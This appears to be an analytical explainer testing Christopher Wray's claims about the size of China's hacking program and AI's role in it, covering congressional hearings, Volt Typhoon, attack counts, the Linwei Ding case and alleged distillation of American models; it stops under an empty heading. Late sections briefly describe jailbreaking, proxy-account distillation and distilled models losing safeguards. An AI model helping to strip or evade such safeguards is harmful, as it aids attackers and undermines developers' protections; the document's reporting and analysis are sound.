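# Christopher Wray's claim that AI amplifies China's hacking program

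## What did Wray claim, and what was said at the January 2024 hearing?

Christopher Wray was director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from August 2017 to January 2025. The FBI enforces US federal law and works against foreign spies in the country, so it is one of the agencies that respond when a foreign state's hackers break into American networks.

During his last three years in office, Wray said many times that China's hacking program is bigger than those of all other major nations combined (the size claim). From January 2023 he linked the program to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that China had built its AI partly on data and intellectual property it had stolen, and that this AI could make Chinese hackers more effective (the amplification claim). He used "hacking program" to mean all the people and organizations that hack for the Chinese state, but he never published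 a definition or a count of its members.

Wray's claim has three parts to check: how big the program is, what the stolen material contributes, and what AI does for the hackers. Each part needs different evidence, and a reader could accept one and doubt the others. Wray often made the claim about size without the other two.

### The wording from 2022 to 2023

Wray made his claim about the size of China's hacking program before he talked about AI. The Washington Times (2022) reported that, in a speech at the Reagan Library in California on 31 January 2022, he called the program "bigger than those of every other major country combined". The speech was mainly about the theft of trade secrets, such as source code from software companies and test data from drug makers. He said the hackers often worked with criminals, whom he called "cyber mercenaries".

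Wray used nearly the same words on 6 July 2022 at the London headquarters of the British security service MI5. He and Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, were addressing business and academic leaders, and it was the first time the heads of the FBI and MI5 had shared a public platform (McCallum and Wray, 2022, *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads*). McCallum left most of the discussion of hacking to Wray. In his prepared remarks, which Politicsweb republished as *FBI and Mi5's warning of Chinese spying in and against the West*, Wray described a "lavishly resourced" program and then made the comparison with every other major country. FCW opened *FBI chief sounds off on China cyber threats* (2022) with that line. The London speech mentions AI only as something worth stealing. Wray named it, along with aviation and pharma, among the Western innovations that interested the Ministry of State Security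 (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

*FBI chief is 'deeply concerned' by China's A.I. program* (Tucker, 2023) reported that Wray told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 19 January 2023 that China's AI program was "built on top of" huge stores of stolen intellectual property and sensitive data. *FBI Director 'Deeply Concerned' by China's AI Advances* (AI Business) quoted a longer passage, in which Wray added that China would use this AI, "unless checked", to advance "that same hacking program", steal more, and repress dissidents. These remarks already outlined his whole argument, that hacking yields data, the data goes into AI, and the AI helps with further hacking. This was a forecast, and Wray did not say in that passage that anyone had seen Chinese hackers use AI. Tucker noted that US counterintelligence officials had already warned about China's AI ambitions in October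 2021.

Wray's claim at Davos about the size of China's hacking program was weaker than his usual one. He said that China had "a bigger hacking program than any other nation", which means only that it is the largest. If China had 30 percent of the world's state hackers and no other country had more than 20 percent, the Davos claim would be true but his usual one would be false. He was probably speaking loosely rather than retreating from the stronger claim, because he repeated it three months later.

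Wray testified on 27 April 2023 before the House appropriations subcommittee that handles the FBI's budget. According to Rev's *FBI Director Wray Appears Before House Committee to Discuss Agency Budget Transcript* (2023), he said that China had a bigger hacking program than every other major nation combined and had stolen more American personal and corporate data than all other nations combined. He also said that if every FBI cyber agent and intelligence analyst worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. Semafor, in *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*, and The Record, in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, both put the ratio in their headlines. Wray did not mention AI in his opening remarks that day.

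In July 2023, Wray raised AI again at a cybersecurity summit in Atlanta. He said that after years of stealing innovation and data, China was in a position to "close the cycle" by using AI to turn what its hackers had already taken into "even more powerful hacking efforts", as The Standard reported in *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology*. China has denied such allegations.

Wray gave the fullest version of the claim on 17 October 2023 at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. The security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were appearing in public together for the first time. According to the transcript (Hoover Institution, 2023), Wray made the size claim early in the discussion and turned to AI when the host, former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, asked about emerging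 technologies. He called AI an "amplifier for all sorts of misconduct". He said its main danger at that moment was that it raised "junior varsity" bad actors (the second team, in American school sports) to varsity level, but that "in fairly short order" it would lift the varsity players too. He said AI could find software vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them, and improve spear phishing, which means sending messages built to fool a particular person. The Chinese, among others, used spear phishing very actively, he said.

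Wray then said that China had stolen more personal and corporate data than any other nation "by orders of magnitude" and was keen to steal American AI too. He said AI could help China exploit that data and so make its hacking program, the world's largest, "that much more effective".

In this passage, Wray described AI as currently helping mostly amateurs. China's state hackers are presumably already skilled, and he expected hackers at that level to benefit in the near future. He also described the role of stolen data differently than he had at Davos. There he said China used the data to build its AI, whereas at Stanford he presented AI mainly as a tool for getting more use out of data China already held, for whatever purpose. Wray did not distinguish between these two claims, and evidence for one would not settle whether the other is true.

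### Volt Typhoon and the router operation

On 31 January 2024, three months after the Stanford event, Wray testified before the House committee on competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Most of the hearing was about a hacking campaign called Volt Typhoon.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that hacks for the Chinese state. The FBI, other US agencies and their Five Eyes partners warned about the group in a joint advisory in May 2023, after finding it inside American critical infrastructure (services like power, water, pipelines and transport). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, summarized the known damage in his opening remarks, published in the committee's transcript, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024). He said the campaign had been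 active since 2021, and that the hackers had got into the systems of about two dozen critical organizations, including some in Hawaii and Guam, and had tried to get into the Texas power grid.

The hackers began by taking over hundreds of small routers in homes and offices and running them as a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under common control. Many of the routers were outdated, and some, according to the witnesses, had been insecure when they were made. Wray told the committee that the routers served to hide China's part in what came next. Their owners were not the real targets. A connection to a water utility looks less suspicious if it comes from a router in an American home than if it comes from abroad.

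From there the hackers used another vulnerability to enter their target network, where they lived off the land, meaning that they used the network's own administration tools and brought in as little of their own software as possible. In his written testimony, *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024), Wray compared this with an earlier generation of hackers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whom the security company Mandiant exposed in 2013. Those hackers used custom-made malware that antivirus programs could easily find. When an intruder lives off the land, antivirus programs have nothing foreign to flag, and a system with default settings logs only a limited part of the intruder's activity. Jen Easterly, who then led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told the committee that the hackers imitated a system administrator so well that "you really can't tell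 it's a Chinese actor".

There was some confusion about malware at the hearing. Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, both spoke of malware inside American utilities. Wray also spoke of "the Volt Typhoon malware", but he was talking about the hijacked routers. Easterly later said that "this is actually not a malware issue". In the infrastructure networks, the main problem was an intruder with access and no obvious malware to find.

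The witnesses said the purpose was pre-positioning, which means getting and keeping access to a system in order to disrupt it later. In his written testimony, Wray cited an assessment by US intelligence agencies that China wanted to be able to cripple vital systems if it invaded Taiwan, to limit American help for the island. That is an inference about intentions, based largely on the choice of targets. Gallagher argued that access to a water plant brings no economic benefit and has no pure intelligence rationale. But Krishnamoorthi acknowledged that the Chinese code had not yet disrupted any American network.

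Wray announced that the FBI had shut down the router botnet through a court-authorized operation on the network itself. He said the botnet included hundreds of routers, and he called the operation an important step with "a whole lot more to do". Easterly's teams had removed Chinese intruders from aviation, water, energy and transportation networks, and she said these finds were "likely just the tip of the iceberg".

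### What Wray told the committee about size and AI

Wray spoke first of the four witnesses. After the announcement about the routers, he offered to "quantify what we're up against". He said the PRC had a bigger hacking program "than that of every major nation combined". He surely meant "every other major nation", since China is itself one. He then immediately gave the 50-to-1 ratio and appealed against cutting the FBI's budget. In the House Select Committee's transcript, his opening statement does not mention AI.

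Gallagher found the ratio stunning and asked Wray to repeat it. Wray said he used "at least" partly because the Chinese government also works with criminal hackers, who multiply its existing force. General Paul Nakasone, who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, later responded that the Americans outnumber the Chinese when the private sector is included.

The written testimony differs from the speech. In it Wray gave the ratio and said that the FBI had over 1,000 cyber staff, which suggests tens of thousands of Chinese hackers, but he did not make the size claim. He mentioned AI once, as an example of an emerging technology that the FBI gathers intelligence on. Wray did put the size claim in writing ten weeks later, alongside the ratio, in his *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024) for the appropriations hearing of 11 April, so its absence from the January testimony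 does not show that the FBI was unwilling to do so.

In his spoken testimony, Wray discussed AI only when asked, and both answers were about propaganda rather than hacking. Gallagher asked about TikTok, the video app whose parent company is Chinese. Wray answered that the Chinese government could use the company's data on American users, and its recommendation algorithm, to influence public opinion, and that AI "enhances all of that". Asked about elections, he said AI would strengthen the information warfare that foreign adversaries already practiced, and he mentioned deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings.

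Wray came closest to the amplification claim near the end of the hearing, in an exchange with Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican. Gimenez thought the real race was for AI, and he first got Easterly to agree that data was the key to it. Then he asked Wray whether TikTok, with 150 million American users, was a security threat because it supplied China with data. Wray said that AI "just amplifies those concerns", because China could collect data on Americans and feed it into "their AI engine". He also raised a larger worry, that the Chinese were trying to steal American AI and might use it to "make their theft even more effective". He gave the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax as an example.

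In that answer, Wray first spoke of AI amplifying concerns about TikTok. If China obtained TikTok's data, it would do so through its power over the parent company, without needing hackers. He turned to hacking in his remark about more effective theft, where he was again speaking of what China might do. The hearing therefore supports the statement that Wray feared AI would strengthen Chinese hacking, but no one there cited a case in which it had done so.

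Shontel Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, did ask for evidence on a related point, whether the CCP was using AI to interfere in US elections. Her time had run out by the time she asked. Easterly deferred to her intelligence colleagues on whether it was happening, but said Americans should expect attempts at interference. Gallagher moved on to the next member before any of those colleagues spoke.

Easterly said the Chinese hackers had taken advantage of "very basic flaws" and that "we've made it easy on them". She blamed decades in which software makers had faced no liability for defective products and had put new features and speed ahead of security. Wray agreed and cited the outdated routers as a good example. Easterly told another member that the organizations at risk could stay safe by doing the basics, which was "not rocket science". Nothing in the witnesses' account of Volt Typhoon required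 AI, and a program that gets into water and power systems through old routers and neglected software is dangerous without it. One could argue from this that AI would add little, or that faster, automated searching would help most against a country with so many easy openings. The testimony is not enough to decide between the two.

### Money and surveillance powers

Wray was also asking Congress for funding. In April 2023, when he introduced the ratio to the appropriations subcommittee, he wanted 192 more cyber positions and a little over $63 million. The House had just passed a bill that would mean a 22 percent cut, according to Matt Cartwright, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Asked what such a cut would do, Wray went through the FBI's work area by area and repeated the size claim when he came to hacking. That budget was still under discussion in January 2024, and in his written testimony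 he gave the ratio directly after warning about what cuts would do to the FBI's work on computer intrusions. In April 2024 he again followed the size claim and the ratio by reminding the committee that its decisions would determine the resources available against Chinese hackers. By then the request for additional cyber money had fallen to $7 million.

The other request concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies target foreigners abroad to collect intelligence. It was due to expire on 19 April 2024. In the House Select Committee's transcript, Wray calls it the FBI's greatest tool against Chinese hacking groups and says that letting it lapse or severely restricting it would be "a form of unilateral disarmament". As an example, he says information from Section 702 showed Chinese state hackers taking their first steps toward a US transportation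 hub, and the FBI warned the operator in time to get them off its network. In his written testimony, he adds that 97 percent of the FBI's raw technical reporting on malicious hackers in the second half of 2023 came from Section 702.

An official who needs funding has a reason to choose the most alarming comparison he can defend, though that doesn't make Wray's claims false. This concern applies most to the ratio, which he gave Congress three times in twelve months while a budget was at stake. It applies less to the size claim, which he had made to British executives and a Stanford audience, who had no say over the FBI's funding.

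In January 2025, in one of his last interviews as director, Wray again said that China's cyber program was bigger than those of every major nation combined, calling it "by far and away the world's largest." Grabien excerpted the passage as *The Chinese Gov't Is Prepositioning on U.S. Civilian Critical Infrastructure*. Wray then discussed pre-positioning, which he thought the public had still not paid enough attention to.

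## Is China's hacking program larger than all the others combined?

One country's hacking program can be larger than another's in staff, spending, operations or stolen data, and Wray seldom said which he meant. The 50-to-1 ratio compares numbers of people. At the January 2024 hearing he also said that the Chinese government had "devoted massive resources" to hacking, which refers to money and effort. He usually made his claim about stolen data separately. He never published a figure for any other country's hackers, budget or operations, so outsiders cannot redo his comparison.

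It is also unclear whether "every other major nation" includes the United States. Literally, it does, because "other" excludes only China. But the American program is largely secret. Wray may have known classified numbers for it, or he may have meant only America's rivals, which would be a much weaker claim.

According to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Ritchie Torres asked General Nakasone whether China was a cyber superpower comparable to the United States. Nakasone called China a "near-peer adversary" and expected the United States to keep its superiority. This doesn't contradict Wray, because Nakasone was talking about capability and Wray's claim is about size. But if China's program is larger than all the others combined, including the American one, Nakasone's answer implies that it is still not the most capable.

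### What the 50-to-1 ratio measures

Wray's written testimony put the FBI's cyber staff at over 1,000, so the ratio implies at least 50,000 Chinese hackers. He did not state this total or explain how the FBI had estimated the number of hackers.

The ratio depends on the size of the FBI's cyber staff as well as on the number of Chinese hackers. If Congress had funded the 192 extra cyber positions Wray requested in 2023, the same 50,000 hackers would have outnumbered 1,192 staff by about 42 to 1. The ratio also cannot show that China's hacking program is larger than those of the other major nations combined, because it leaves those nations out.

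Wray had a reason to compare China's hackers with the FBI. He wrote that they attempt several operations a day in "domestic Internet space", where only the FBI has the authority to monitor and disrupt them. But many others also defend American networks, including staff at the National Security Agency, Cyber Command, CISA, allied governments and private companies. Nakasone was referring to the private companies when he replied that "we outnumber them".

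He gave no figures, but he was very likely right. Harry Coker, then the national cyber director, told the same hearing that the United States had about half a million unfilled cyber jobs, ten times the implied number of Chinese hackers. But defenders are spread over a huge number of organizations. Easterly said that a small utility might have two people working on security, who might also handle its administration or finances. Hackers can choose which utility to attack, and a water plant gets no help from extra defenders at a bank.

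Wray's point about criminal hackers would make the true gap wider than 50 to 1, but he later said that partnerships helped make up for the difference in numbers. He said the FBI's cyber operations almost always involve foreign partners, sometimes 10 or 20 of them, and he compared the effect to two and two making five.

Many of China's hackers work on Asian and European targets or on surveillance inside China, so the number facing American defenders on a given day must be smaller than the total. Wray's prepared remarks covered China's hackers in general, but Gallagher, when he asked Wray to repeat the ratio, described it as covering people in China "focusing on America", and Wray did not correct him.

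### Who counts as a Chinese hacker

According to *Here to stay* (Hmaidi, 2023), a report for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, China's state hacking began in the PLA. The United States kept naming and indicting the hackers, which was awkward for Beijing because it could not plausibly deny responsibility for its own soldiers. From about 2015 the PLA concentrated on preparing for combat, and the MSS came to oversee most state hacking abroad, much of it through contractors, front companies and universities. Hmaidi lists 20 leading Chinese groups with their suspected sponsors. Eleven have links to the MSS, mostly as proxies, two have links to the PLA, two are nationalist volunteers, and five have unknown sponsors.

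A full headcount would also include people who work for the police. The MERICS report describes contractors who help the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, collect evidence for interrogations, wipe devices and censor. Some of the same contractors hack foreign targets for the MSS. The count may also need to include militias. Qihoo 360, a large security company, leads a center that may develop "cyber militia and teams", according to *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024).

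In February 2024, someone posted internal files from the contractor i-Soon online, giving outsiders a rare look at such a company. The files included records of work for police and intelligence bureaus, and chats in which employees complained about their pay. i-Soon seemed to be an ordinary business seeking government contracts, some of them small. If Wray's total includes companies like this, it probably includes many hackers of modest skill.

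It is hard to say how many of a contractor's employees belong in the total. In RUSI's 2025 paper *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem*, Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, separated front companies, which do little real business, from firms such as i-Soon and Integrity Tech, which also have ordinary customers. Integrity Tech is linked to the hacking group Flax Typhoon, but it also has about a fifth of China's cybersecurity training market. An analyst who counted its whole staff would get a far larger total than one who counted only the few who break into foreign networks.

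Benincasa quoted Wray's claim in his 2024 article and answered that it obscures how much China relies on a small group of elite researchers. They look for zero-days, software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed. By his account, government agencies collect the flaws and pass them to contractors, who use them against foreign targets.

His evidence comes from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. From 2017 to 2023, Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of all the vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android. A few people did much of this work. In the last three of those years, a company called Cyber Kunlun made over 40 percent of the Chinese reports to Microsoft. One researcher, Yuki Chen, made over 60 percent of Cyber Kunlun's reports, or about a quarter of all Chinese reports to Microsoft. When Chen left Qihoo 360 in 2020 to help found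 Cyber Kunlun, Qihoo's reports to Microsoft fell sharply.

Since September 2021, China has required organizations doing business there to report any zero-day to the authorities within 48 hours. Benincasa thinks the MSS probably examines these flaws for use in espionage. The bounty records can't show this because they list only flaws that researchers reported to the manufacturers, who could then fix them. If he is right, losing a dozen top researchers could hurt the program more than losing a thousand ordinary contractors. Headcount would then be a poor measure of the threat, whether or not AI makes staff numbers matter less.

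### Counts of attacks and vulnerabilities

Researchers cannot count China's hackers, so they count detected and traced attacks instead. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led from Heidelberg, does this from public reports. Hmaidi used its data to compare countries from 2005 to 2023. China came first with 240 attacks, followed by Russia with 158, Iran with 103 and North Korea with 74. The other three total 335, so China's count is about 72 percent of theirs. By this measure, China's program is the largest but is not larger than the others combined, and including more countries would only raise the others' total.

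Hmaidi's chart of attack types shows 189 cases of data theft for China, about as many as for Russia, Iran and North Korea combined. Wray may therefore have been closer to the truth about theft than about hacking in general, although the chart shows the number of thefts, not the amount of data taken.

These counts are not a good measure of program size. EuRepoC can record only attacks that became public, and Hmaidi warned that the data probably undercount attacks by democracies, including the United States. The chart shows no more than a few dozen attacks by the United States. The attacks also differ enormously in scale. A single campaign, the 2021 hack of Microsoft's Exchange email servers, affected an estimated 250,000 targets.

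The way China hacks probably also lowers its count. Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, explained that reports on Chinese hacking often describe one broad campaign against a common product, such as Microsoft's SharePoint servers, without listing the victims. EuRepoC has to record such a campaign as one operation. Russian groups often try to be noticed, for example by flooding public websites with traffic until they fail, and each of those attacks is easy to count. A fair comparison would therefore probably raise China's count relative to Russia's, though nobody can say by how much.

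The newer EuRepoC figures do not settle the question. Rottinger and colleagues counted 34 operations attributed to China in 2025, only four of them against members of the European Union. Their paper is about Europe and has no matching worldwide totals for Russia, Iran and North Korea. The previous edition, *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* by Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, found 13 times as many Chinese operations worldwide as against EU members from 2022 to 2024. Private companies' data is also incomplete. Cisco Talos' *State-sponsored threats* reports that the company's investigations of China-linked activity rose by nearly 75 percent in 2025, which suggests growth but does not show how China compares with all other countries combined.

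A comparison of zero-days is more favorable to Wray. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of 2025, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited that year. It linked at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups, more than to any other state's. SecurityWeek reported that Google attributed 12 to state espionage groups of all countries, plus three more that were likely theirs. Seven of the 12 firm cases were Chinese, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. China therefore accounted for more than all other states combined, with seven of 12 firm cases, or about 10 of 15 if the likely ones are included.

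That result is fragile. In 2024, Charrier and colleagues linked as many zero-days to North Korea alone as to China, five each. In 2025, they attributed 15 zero-days, and likely three more, to commercial spyware companies, which was more than they attributed to state espionage groups. These companies sell largely to governments. If governments other than China's were behind even half of those cases, their combined total would exceed China's. Google's count, like EuRepoC's, also includes only what someone has detected.

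American intelligence agencies also rank China at or near the top of cyber threats. In their 2025 threat assessment, they called China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, business and infrastructure networks, as quoted by MeriTalk. The 2026 assessment lists China and Russia together as the most persistent cyber adversaries, according to ExecutiveGov. These rankings measure danger to the United States, and a country could come first without having more hackers than all the others combined. It seems safe to say that China has the largest program among America's main rivals. The public evidence on whether it is larger than all the others combined is mixed, and the answer depends on what one counts.

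### China's denials

The Chinese government denies that it hacks other countries in this way. When American officials raised Volt Typhoon, Chinese officials usually blamed it on a criminal outfit, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in detail that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, citing internet addresses that had appeared in security companies' reports on such a gang. It also accused American agencies of inventing the link to Beijing to win larger budgets and keep their surveillance powers under Section 702.

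Wray did ask for money and for Section 702 while warning about Volt Typhoon, so the motive is real. But a motive does not show that anyone invented the evidence. Shared internet addresses are also weak support for the ransomware theory, because when hackers work through hijacked machines, investigators often see only the last machine in the chain, and two unrelated groups can use the same machine.

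The same problem affects accusations against China. MERICS noted that China has a quarter of the world's internet users and many poorly protected servers, so an attack from a Chinese address does not prove that the government was involved. Careful investigators therefore combine several kinds of evidence, such as the vulnerability used, the hours the attackers worked and similarities to earlier attacks. An article from DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, treats China's account of Volt Typhoon as disinformation that uses technical evidence, and urges governments to correct it at once.

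China also replies that the United States is the real hacker. Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking* reported that researchers at the security company SentinelOne found most of these accusations unsubstantiated. Many relied on American intelligence documents that had already leaked. That is a fair criticism of China's evidence, but the leaked documents do confirm that the United States hacks foreign networks on a large scale. The claim about the size of China's program therefore depends heavily on whether the comparison includes the United States.

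Chinese officials reportedly came close to dropping the denial at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the officials linked years of intrusions into American ports, water utilities and airports to US support for Taiwan. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quoted the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. Beijing has not confirmed this account. If it is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a criminal gang was responsible, since extortionists have little reason to care about Taiwan. But the account concerns responsibility for one campaign and does not show how many hackers China has.

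## Can stolen data and technology make AI-assisted hacking stronger?

Wray argues that China could "close the cycle." In this cycle, Chinese hackers steal data and technology, Chinese developers use them to improve AI, and the hackers use the better AI to steal more.

The loop works only if the stolen material makes China's AI better than it would otherwise be. If Chinese developers could have built equally good AI without it, the hackers might still benefit from AI, but not because of the theft. Wray had in mind both stolen data (personal and corporate) and stolen AI technology, and the two would help in different ways.

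### Personal records

Spies can use AI on stolen personal records to choose targets and deceive them. Suppose they hold the background checks of government employees and a credit bureau's files. Both contain Social Security numbers, so a simple program without AI can match them and list the employees who have security clearances and heavy debts. A language model could then read each person's file, work out which bank or clinic that person expects to hear from, and write a convincing email in good English. This part of Wray's argument is plausible because AI could do this for thousands of people, while human hackers can do it only for a few important targets.

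Training a model on millions of stolen names and birth dates would not make it better at finding flaws in software, because that data contains no code. To build a model that can find flaws, developers first train it on huge amounts of text and program code. They then give it problems with answers that a computer can check, such as finding an input that makes a program crash, and adjust the model so that successful approaches become more likely. The result depends mainly on the code, the computing power and the training method.

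The two uses are easy to confuse because people call both kinds of material "data". At Stanford, Wray spoke about exploiting data China already held, but Condoleezza Rice summed up his remarks as "more data training the model on more data", according to the Hoover Institution transcript.

Stolen source code is more useful to hackers than either of them acknowledged that day. Wray had listed it among China's targets in his 2022 speech at the Reagan Library. An AI that can read code could search a commercial product's private code for flaws that outsiders would struggle to find. The theft would help the hackers directly, even if it didn't improve the AI.

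At the January 2024 hearing, though, Wray's example was Equifax, which keeps credit histories. In 2017 hackers got in through a known flaw that Equifax had not fixed in its web software. They took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million Americans, along with at least 10 million driver's license numbers and about 200,000 people's payment card numbers. In February 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against four members of China's military. China denied involvement, and the evidence has not been tested at trial.

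William Barr, then the attorney general, said when he announced the charges that such thefts could feed China's development of AI tools and help its spies choose targets. This was almost three years before Wray's speech at Davos. But Barr was describing a possibility, and the charges covered only the theft. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has since used the Equifax records to train an AI, or used an AI to search them.

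In the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party hearing, chairman Mike Gallagher mentioned two other breaches, at the health insurer Anthem and at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. The agency lost background investigation files on more than 21 million people. Those files would be even more useful to a spy than credit records because they list relatives, debts and foreign contacts, but they are more than ten years old. Although birth dates stay the same, jobs, addresses and debts change, so the records become less useful for deceiving people every year.

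### The Google trade secrets

Stolen AI technology could improve China's AI more directly. The best-known criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. A company could use such designs to build a machine for training large models, but Ding did not take a finished model.

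While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes how he pitched his company at an investor event in Beijing in November 2023, weeks before he resigned.

A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing power up to "the international level".

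In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

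The case shows that someone took valuable AI technology with a Chinese business in mind, but it is a poor example of Wray's loop. Ding was an employee copying files he could already access, so the theft involved no hacking. Wray did tell the January 2024 hearing that China uses insiders to steal the same things its hackers want, and he might have counted a case like this one. But the prosecutors could not prove that Ding knew he was helping the Chinese government, and a Chinese start-up is not a hacking unit. A developer also needs more than blueprints. Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security service, said at Stanford that stolen intellectual property does more harm when the thief also acquires the expertise to go with it.

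### Distillation

The largest allegations concern distillation, in which a developer sends a strong AI model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes developers querying a model millions of times through the interface that ordinary customers use.

This differs from hacking because the developer never has to enter the other company's network or copy its model. The developer may use false names and break the terms of service, but it gets the same kind of answers as any customer. Distillation is also a normal technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) described a long-running debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

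News coverage has sometimes blurred the difference between distillation and breaking into networks. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused China-based groups of large-scale distillation in April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described them as cracking into American networks. According to Axios, Kratsios accused them of two methods that don't require breaking into a company's network: using proxy accounts, which hide who is using the model, and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

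The House Select Committee on China, which had heard Wray in January 2024, made an early official accusation in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. In a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI reported that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from, and that some employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The Taipei Times (2026) account of the memo does not give the number of requests.

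Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

A small number of exchanges can still matter, because developers use such data late in training, when they need good examples more than large amounts of text. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes a late training stage that used about 800,000 examples. The same paper shows that distillation, in which smaller models were trained on R1's outputs, made those models much better at reasoning.

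Anthropic said the three companies had targeted Claude's strengths in reasoning, coding and using software tools. An AI hacker needs the same skills. OpenAI and Anthropic warned that a distilled copy often loses the original's safeguards, so it might help with an attack that the original would refuse. Distillation is therefore probably the best support for the middle step of Wray's loop, although he never mentioned it in the speeches and hearings where he made the argument.

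Anthropic also warned that foreign labs "can then feed" such capabilities into military and intelligence systems, but it gave no example of one doing so. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and Anthropic used its announcement to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders cannot check its account data, but its accusations are specific. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

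During peer review of the R1 paper at the journal *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' AI. That could explain some similarities between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models, but it does not address OpenAI's later claims about disguised accounts.

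The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of AI Hegemonism Amid Tech Theft Allegations*. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two replies are consistent if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distill only their own models or models they have permission to use. But it is hard to see why it would defend the practice so firmly if no Chinese company had used it on an American model.

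American officials have not agreed on how much Chinese companies gain from distilling American models. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can appear to perform comparably on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA later named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of how those companies build models rather than a supplement. If Kratsios is right, a hacker with a distilled model may get disappointing results on hard tasks that the tests don't cover.

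### From a company's model to a state hacker

Even if all the distillation claims are true, they show only that companies copied from other companies. The copying would strengthen the hacking program only if someone in it used the resulting models. Chinese law obliges organizations to support the state's intelligence work, so the government could probably demand help from MiniMax or Moonshot, though this does not show that it has.

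DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own computers. Hackers could then benefit from any distillation behind R1 without contacting DeepSeek, and could remove the remaining safeguards in private.

This makes the last step of the loop easy, but it also weakens the idea that the loop favors China. Russian and Iranian hackers can download the same model, and so can the people defending an American water company. Chinese hackers can also use open-weight models that American companies have published, without stealing anything. China would gain a special advantage only if its companies kept their best models private and shared them with the state.

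### What China has without stealing

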